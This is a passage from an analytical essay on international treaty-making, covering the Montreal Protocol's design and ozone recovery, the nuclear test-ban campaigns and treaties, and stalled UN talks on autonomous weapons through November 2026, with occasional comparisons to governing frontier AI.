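The number of ratifications matters less for the Montreal Protocol than for the landmine ban, because the Protocol's threshold also depended on consumption. The landmine ban took effect after any forty states had ratified it. The Protocol needed only eleven ratifications, but from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Governments could therefore ratify without fear that they would have to cut CFCs while their main competitors did not. By 1 January 1989, the earliest date the Protocol could take effect, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it.

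Members then had to restrict trade with states that had not joined. From 1990 they could not import CFCs from these states. Bans on importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow, and members agreed to study whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. From 1993 a member that exported CFCs to a non-member had to count them as its own consumption. The import bans targeted non-compliance more than non-membership, because members could exempt a non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data.

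A simple calculation brings out what this did to a government's choice. Suppose that joining costs a country c, and that its own cuts in CFCs bring it a benefit b. If b is smaller than c, the country does better outside the treaty however many others join. It enjoys the ozone that they protect, and it can sell them CFCs or attract their factories. Now let t(p) be the trade that an outsider loses when a share p of the world market is inside the treaty, and let s be any payment that members receive for joining. The country joins if

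b + s + t(p) > c.

As an invented example, let c be 10, b be 4 and t(p) be 0.1 for each percentage point of the market that members make up. Without payments, the country joins only once members make up more than 60% of the market. If consumption is a rough guide to market share, a treaty that starts with two thirds of consumption has already passed this threshold. A payment of 3 would lower the threshold to 30%.

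These are thresholds in Granovetter's sense, except that negotiators could shift them by design. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett regards the trade limits as central to the treaty's success because they changed countries' incentives. Countries had gained by leaving the work to others, but now each wanted to be where most of the others were. South Korea, which had many refrigerators, cars and electronic goods to sell abroad, is the best example. It first expanded its production of CFCs, then joined the treaty because it saw that it might lose its export markets, according to Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996).

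Trade limits were a weaker threat to China and India, which could sell to large markets at home. In the example above, if the loss of trade never exceeded 2, the country would stay out unless it received more than 4. Both governments could also argue on grounds of fairness, since countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. The original treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay the cuts by ten years, and richer members promised to help them obtain substitutes. But the treaty set up no fund, and neither China nor India signed.

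### London and the rules for revision

In London in June 1990 the members agreed to end consumption of CFCs by 2000 and added more chemicals to the treaty. They also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had demanded money, so the fund probably mattered more to them than the trade limits, which they also faced by then. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that rich countries could afford such payments because substitutes were available or likely, which kept the cost of ending production low compared with the benefit. The fund still operates, and the parties approved another $695 million for it in Kigali in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes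 aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

The treaty provided for its own revision, which let governments move in three years from agreeing to cut CFCs by 50% to agreeing to phase them out. From 1990 on, expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Based on these reviews, members could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, if necessary by a two-thirds vote of parties that accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption of those chemicals. These decisions bound all members, even those that voted against them, without new ratification. Adding a chemical to the list required an amendment, which states had to ratify. In 1992 members used the quicker procedure to bring the CFC phase-out in industrial countries forward to 1996. The UN's scientific panel on AI lacks the ozone panels' advantage of reporting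 to governments that have already accepted duties and can raise them by a vote.

### Experts or interests

The political scientist Peter Haas credits an epistemic community with helping to protect the ozone layer. Such a community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whom governments treat as authoritative. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. They did this by persuading others and, in some cases, by holding decision-making posts themselves.

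The second route makes the theory hard to test. A list of the network's members drawn from Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. If the people who made US policy belonged to the community, its influence on that policy is partly true by definition. The theory also does not easily explain why Britain resisted deep cuts until after Montreal, since British scientists discovered the ozone hole and the British government could read the same journals as the US government. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), also doubts that the scientists shared a policy, since many of them avoided recommending one. She gives more weight to officials, especially at the EPA, who selected and framed the science for people in power.

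Interest-based accounts explain the division between governments better. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, sort states by how vulnerable they are to environmental damage and what preventing it would cost them. "Pushers" are vulnerable and can act cheaply, while "draggers" are less vulnerable and face high costs. "Intermediates" score high on both measures and "bystanders" low on both. The scheme fits the most important case poorly, because it classifies the United States as an intermediate even though the country demanded the deepest cuts.

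Sunstein explains the American position using the EPA's estimates of what the United States would gain from the Protocol and what it would gain by making the same cuts alone. Sunstein takes the figures from Barrett, and the dollar amounts are in 1985 prices.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
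| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have repaid the United States 65 times its cost. Sunstein concludes that the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do. But the treaty looks far more necessary from the last row than from the dollar figures. Cuts by the United States alone would mainly have delayed the damage. By 2100 they would have made almost no difference, because growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed the ozone they had saved.

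The monetary estimates are open to doubt. They depend on projections of skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives great weight to people not yet born. The EPA also had reasons to want a favourable result. Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all. Sunstein replies in effect that how the estimates were perceived mattered more than how accurate they were, since no systematic analysis of the late 1980s suggested that the treaty was a bad bargain for the United States.

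This concession means that scientists deserve much of the credit after all. Governments could not see a benefit in protecting ozone until chemists told them that CFCs destroyed it, and the estimates changed as the science did. The best evidence is DuPont's behaviour in March 1988. Early that month its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel set up by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere too, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Senate had approved the Protocol in the meantime, but the Protocol required only a 50% cut.

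The explanations based on interests and on expert findings are more compatible than their proponents suggest, because interests explain fairly well which governments led and which resisted, and expert findings explain why so many of them changed position between 1986 and 1990.

### The unexplained hole

The ozone hole looks like an ideal focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem, but scientists did not yet know its cause when diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Chlorine from CFCs was one candidate, and changes in polar winds and in solar activity were others. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from Chile while the diplomats met, and NASA released the first results two weeks after the signing. Popular histories nevertheless often treat the hole as the event that produced the treaty, and Sunstein believes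 that its vividness transformed the negotiations.

Negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions for that reason. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), therefore thinks its direct effect was small. He gives more weight to the 1986 assessment, which the different sides accepted as authoritative, and to American officials who held to an extreme demand for months despite growing opposition at home and abroad. Litfin agrees that the hole was formally excluded from the negotiations but still considers it important. She thinks it allowed people to imagine a catastrophe and made caution respectable, even for those who never cited it.

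Litfin's claim is plausible but hard to check, because an influence that nobody mentions leaves little evidence. The timing gives Parson some support, since the Community knew about the hole from May 1985 and was still offering only a freeze in early 1987. The hole is a better explanation for the London agreement, because by then researchers had traced the hole to chlorine, and the Community, which had recently opposed deep cuts, was pressing for a timetable to end CFCs entirely.

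### Substitutes and a small industry

The CFC industry was also unusually manageable for governments. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and the same companies could expect to sell the replacements, so a ban did not threaten their whole business. ICI had come to accept a ban by 1990, for much the same reason as DuPont.

*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues that companies had power of their own because the solution was mainly technological. Falkner accepts only in part the usual account, in which states set a standard and companies then invent a way to meet it. Companies knew which alternatives were feasible and how soon, so regulators depended on them. Companies also depended on regulators, because the substitutes cost more than CFCs and few customers would have bought them without the prospect of a ban. Uncertainty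 about substitutes helps to explain why governments accepted a 50% cut in CFCs in 1987 but did not agree to a full phase-out until 1990.

Some of the replacements caused new problems. According to a Duke University timeline, the industry moved first to HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do, and then to HFCs, which hardly affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2007 the members agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner, and in Kigali in 2016 they agreed to phase down HFCs, using an ozone treaty to slow climate change.

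### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

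The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes the larger hole to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

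Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended in 2010, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government treated the production as illegal rather than defending it, and inspected factories. Emissions fell again. By the test of excuses and disapproval, the rule had become a norm even for a country that once refused to sign the treaty.

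A larger problem today is that the treaty's members exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the members assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape and that its production would decline, but actual emissions are much higher. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

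## The campaigns against nuclear testing

Campaigners against nuclear testing had to win over both the United States and the Soviet Union, which were preparing for war with each other, whereas the governments that had to agree on CFCs were mostly trading partners. The campaigners' efforts contributed to two treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took effect within ten weeks of being signed, but it still allowed underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. It is still not in force, but only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century.

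### Ash, milk and teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. This test, Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Montford (2003) consider it certain that radiation contributed to his death.

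A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked the nuclear powers for a "standstill agreement" on tests, even if disarmament had to wait. Because the proposal covered only tests, a government could accept it without giving up any bombs, and other countries could easily notice if it kept setting off large ones in the open air.

President Eisenhower saw that testing was hurting his country's reputation abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council that May. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the bombs, and the Pentagon believed that tests kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the AEC.

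Fallout gave critics an argument against testing that people could accept whatever they thought of deterrence. Fallout contains strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and settles in the growing bones of children who drink it. The AEC denied that atmospheric tests harmed health, but its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. In 1957, Norman Cousins, the editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, co-founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) to take the case to the general public. The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists against testing and delivered them to the UN in January 1958.

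In St. Louis, the physician Louise Reiss and her colleagues asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. They examined almost 320,000 teeth, according to Ploughshares' *Banding Together for a Nuclear Test Ban*. The survey's best-known result is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This result came too late to influence the 1963 treaty, although Ploughshares and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both present it as an influence. Children begin to lose their baby teeth at about six, so those born in 1963 still had theirs when governments signed. By then the survey had published only a smaller rise among children born in the early 1950s. The survey may have mattered more because tens of thousands of families learned about fallout by taking part.

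A 2001 study by the US National Cancer Institute tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths. No doctor could have identified which deaths fallout had caused. Although the victims were innocent, the causal chain was long and statistical, so fallout fits Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis less well than landmines do. Measurement partly made up for this, because laboratories could detect fallout in ordinary milk without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

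### The moratorium of 1958

The three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two did. IPPNW's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) recounts that Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had come to think that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains".

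Before committing himself, Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer as the Conference of Experts and compared detection by air sampling, sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Their report gave governments a common technical basis, much as the 1986 assessment later did for ozone. But the experts left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

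On 22 August, a day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. All three powers hurried through some last tests, began talks in Geneva on 31 October, and then held no full-scale tests for nearly three years. France, which had no part in the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

New American data soon suggested that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes. The data later proved misleading, but they strengthened the opponents of a ban. Physicists also worked out that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less, a technique they called decoupling. Even so, by the spring of 1960 negotiators had agreed in outline on a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, which would be halted temporarily. The leaders had only to settle the number of inspections and the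 length of the halt at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement there.

The moratorium rested only on parallel announcements, and military leaders in both countries wanted to end it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and exploded a 50-megaton bomb in October. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers held a record 178 tests in 1962 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

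### Inspections

Seismologists could record a distant tremor but could not always tell whether an earthquake or a bomb had caused it. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to a sample of the unidentified tremors. For some time it sought 20 visits a year, enough to check about a fifth of those on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year.

If a state hides k tests among N such tremors and inspectors visit q of them at random, the chance that they find at least one test is roughly

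1 − (1 − q/N)^k.

With N at 100, the chances are as follows.

| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% |
| 20 | 20% | 67% |

Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites, so their chances would have been better than this. A government considering a series of secret tests would have run a serious risk of being caught even under a modest quota. By the end of 1962 the Kennedy administration thought eight to ten visits were enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three.

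The two sides were close on the number of inspections, but that was probably not the real obstacle. Khrushchev believed that inspectors would spy, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, and no number of inspections would have changed that. When an American and British delegation reached Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection.

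The negotiators got around the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and Khrushchev had turned it down. He now accepted a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, and the delegations finished the text in ten days. Each country would check compliance with its own instruments. This was possible because the radioactive debris that made atmospheric tests dangerous also made them easy to detect, as it drifted across borders and reached other countries' milk and air samplers. Underground tests usually trapped the debris, which prevented most of the harm but also removed the best evidence of a test. The treaty does forbid an underground explosion if its debris leaves the country, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* points out.

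### Protesters, scientists and rival powers

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back* emphasises public pressure and the work of Cousins, who met Kennedy in November 1962 and then carried messages between him and Khrushchev. The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited SANE, Pauling and Women Strike for Peace with persuading the president, rather than the government's own arms controllers. Women Strike for Peace had begun with a one-day protest in November 1961.

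The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more weight to scientists who worked across the Cold War divide, especially at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. He argues that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach the leaders but easy for the leaders to act once persuaded, while American officials were easier to reach but much less able to change policy. Physics Today's review of his book, *Unarmed Forces*, finds the argument powerful. A 1972 Soviet assessment, made available by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, lists the 1963 treaty among the results of Pugwash proposals. It comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash committee and had reason to praise its work. The scientists' most concrete proposal came in 1962, when American and Soviet participants suggested monitoring a comprehensive test ban with sealed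 automatic seismic stations, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev took up the suggestion, but the talks on a comprehensive ban broke down anyway, and a ban on atmospheric tests did not need the stations.

The documents that Burr and Montford collected show a third motive. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers and worried most about China. His advisers hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing, and he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, but he had his own fear, which was a nuclear-armed West Germany.

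Shared interests best explain why two enemies could sign a treaty. Both already had large arsenals and could afford to test underground, which was more expensive. Shared interests explain the treaty's contents less well. Because it allowed underground tests, the ban was a weak barrier to new nuclear powers, as some of Kennedy's advisers realised, and China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the signing. But the ban met the public complaint about fallout almost exactly. Public pressure explains little about the timing, because the protests were already large in 1958 and did not prevent the record number of tests in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, which brought both leaders close to nuclear war, is a more convincing reason why they tried again.

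### What the partial ban left undone

The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. About three quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, even though France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It also weakened the campaign. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the movement's decline to exhaustion, the Vietnam War and the widespread belief that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the nuclear danger. Kimball and Boese also think the treaty reduced pressure for a comprehensive ban by ending the most visible part of the arms race. A rule on AI that prevented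 only conspicuous accidents could similarly weaken demands to deal with loss of control.

### The return of the comprehensive ban

Mikhail Gorbachev revived the issue by stopping Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended the halt through 1986, although the United States kept testing. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes the role of the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, one of the scientists who advised him to extend it. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, in a country that Khrushchev had closed to all inspectors. This episode supports Evangelista better than the 1963 treaty does, because private scientists arranged access that official negotiators had failed to secure.

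Governments without nuclear weapons then tried to extend the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to underground tests. The treaty lets a third of its members call a conference on amendments, and a group led by Mexico, Indonesia and four other states secured one, which met in New York in January 1991. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original members, and the United States and Britain refused. The delegates could only vote to keep the matter under discussion.

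The end of the Cold War did more to advance a test ban. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, France paused in 1992, and the US Congress imposed a moratorium after a final American test that September. In late 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously supported negotiations on a ban, which opened in the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. States without nuclear weapons gained leverage in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating a test ban by the end of 1996.

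France announced in June 1995 that it would hold up to eight more tests in the South Pacific before signing a test ban. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, Greenpeace sailed to the test site, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. France stopped after six tests. Before the first test, France had also declared support for a ban with no exception for small explosions, and the United States took the same position a day later. The nuclear powers had been arguing over how large an exception to allow, so the protests may have helped produce a stricter treaty, although each government had other reasons too. China held its last announced test in July 1996.

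### India's veto and the 44 states

India, whose prime minister had first proposed a halt to testing, blocked the draft treaty. It objected that the draft set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and that the treaty could not take effect until India joined. Because the Conference works by consensus, the negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without an adopted text (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Australia took the draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

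The Assembly adopted the test ban as the Conference had left it, whereas supporters of the landmine ban, who also left a consensus forum, then wrote a new text. The test ban treaty required 44 named states to ratify it before it could take effect. These were the states that had taken part in the Conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on such a rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but any of the 44 states, including India, could still keep it out of force by not ratifying it.

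Such a rule is likely to fail even when almost every state is willing. If each of 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 0.95^44, or about 10%. In practice, the decisions depend on one another. Pakistan watches India, India watches China, and China has long seemed to be waiting for the United States. In Granovetter's terms, these states have thresholds that have not yet been met, and the United States would probably have to move first. President Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification required two thirds in favour. Republican senators argued that the treaty would hold back the American arsenal while other countries cheated.

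The ozone negotiators had the same worry about competitors outside the treaty, but they required ratification only by enough countries to account for two thirds of consumption. Governments drafting a treaty on frontier AI would face the same choice. They might want to require the United States and China to ratify, which would give each a veto.

The treaty now has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tonga ratified in July 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The Council's list of missing states also includes Indonesia, which ratified in 2012.

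### Obeyed but not in force

India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and then stopped. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs most of the planned monitoring network, though formally on a provisional basis. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a group that campaigns for the treaty, says that no state is openly violating the treaty.

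This restraint does not prove that governments feel bound by a norm. The United States has held over 1,000 tests and has an advantage in data and computer simulation, which it could lose if others resumed testing. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports warnings from specialists that new American tests would give rivals a chance to catch up. India is stronger evidence of a norm. Some of its own weapons scientists believe that its hydrogen bomb failed in 1998, which gives it a technical reason to test again, yet it has not done so for 28 years. Another test would have risked sanctions and the loss of nuclear trade with other countries. Those penalties exist because other governments treat testing as unacceptable, whatever India itself thinks.

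Until the treaty enters into force, though, its organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site. The powers also rely on an understanding that the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but distant instruments may miss the smallest ones.

### Threats and accusations since 2023

Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, saying it only wanted to match the American position. It kept its signature and promised not to test first. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) ("A treaty untested by time") reports that the Russian authorities blame the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect.

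On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions. President Putin responded by asking officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

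The next day the United States cast the only vote against the yearly test-ban resolution in a General Assembly committee, with 168 states in favour and three abstaining, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) says the country is not currently pursuing ratification and so cannot support calls for it. The United States had also opposed such resolutions under George W. Bush, so the vote was not unprecedented.

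In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive, as the Arms Control Association explains. The dispute has revived the 1959 problem of how to detect small underground tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of secret testing that Washington suspects in China.

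The United States had not resumed nuclear explosions by October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Trump has not repeated the threat, while the Arms Control Association believes that the White House is still exploring its options. The norm has at least shaped what each side says. Trump justified his order by accusing others of testing, and Russia and China denied the accusation instead of claiming a right to test. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect such excuses and denials where a norm exists, but these would not stop a government that had persuaded itself that its rivals were cheating. American officials are now trying to resolve the suspicion directly. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing China to exchange visits to nuclear sites.

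## Why autonomous weapons still have no treaty

Governments finished writing the test-ban treaty, though it is not in force. They have not begun negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, despite discussing them since 2014. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for moving to negotiations, and five voted against. Three weeks later, a conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate.

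### From a campaign to guiding principles

A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 to seek a ban on autonomous weapons before armies began to use them. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign, helped to found it, and Human Rights Watch provided its first coordinator, so the issue had a gatekeeper's backing from the start.

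Governments took up the issue of autonomous weapons quickly. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss it, and their experts first met the following May. A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a person must keep. At a review conference in December 2021, the members could not agree to negotiate anything stronger.

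In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons. Guterres asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

### Four years of votes

Supporters also turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes some weeks later.

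The first resolution, in 2023, mainly asked the secretary-general to collect views for a report. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against it in the committee. The next resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 text asked the Geneva experts to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The 2026 text called on the convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

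| Year | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Votes in favour in the full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 | Talks open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 | Elements of a possible instrument |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Negotiations under the convention |

The Assembly figures for the first two years come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the 2025 figure comes from the UN General Assembly's own record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Small changes in these totals mean little. The number in favour rose from 161 to 166 between the two votes of 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, which had no vote counted in the first, voted in favour in the second.

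Support for the resolution held steady as its requests became more demanding, which suggests that the proposed rule was gaining standing. But the United States, the most important military power, voted for the resolution in 2023 and then joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting against it in 2026.

From the first vote, more than two-thirds of all states supported the proposal, over twice the one-third minimum that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with tipping. No cascade followed, because a vote for negotiations does not oblige a government to accept a rule. Far fewer governments were willing to press for a rule. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, puts the coalition that demanded a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026 at 50 states, including France and Germany but not Britain. The Red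 Cross counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations on a legal instrument.

The landmine ban had similar support in the UN General Assembly, but its supporters could then join the Ottawa process. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons kept sending the matter back to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus.

### Five days in Geneva

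The convention's members held their seventh review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol due by 2028.

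*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. It was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a binding treaty. Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions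 and restrictions was gone.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty. The members now have a deadline and an instrument to work on, but they have to agree on it by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it again in 2028.

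Activists blamed both Russia and the United States. The record of the final night points more clearly to Russia, whose delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had worked to weaken earlier drafts and preferred voluntary guidelines, so it had little reason to object while Russia was refusing to agree.

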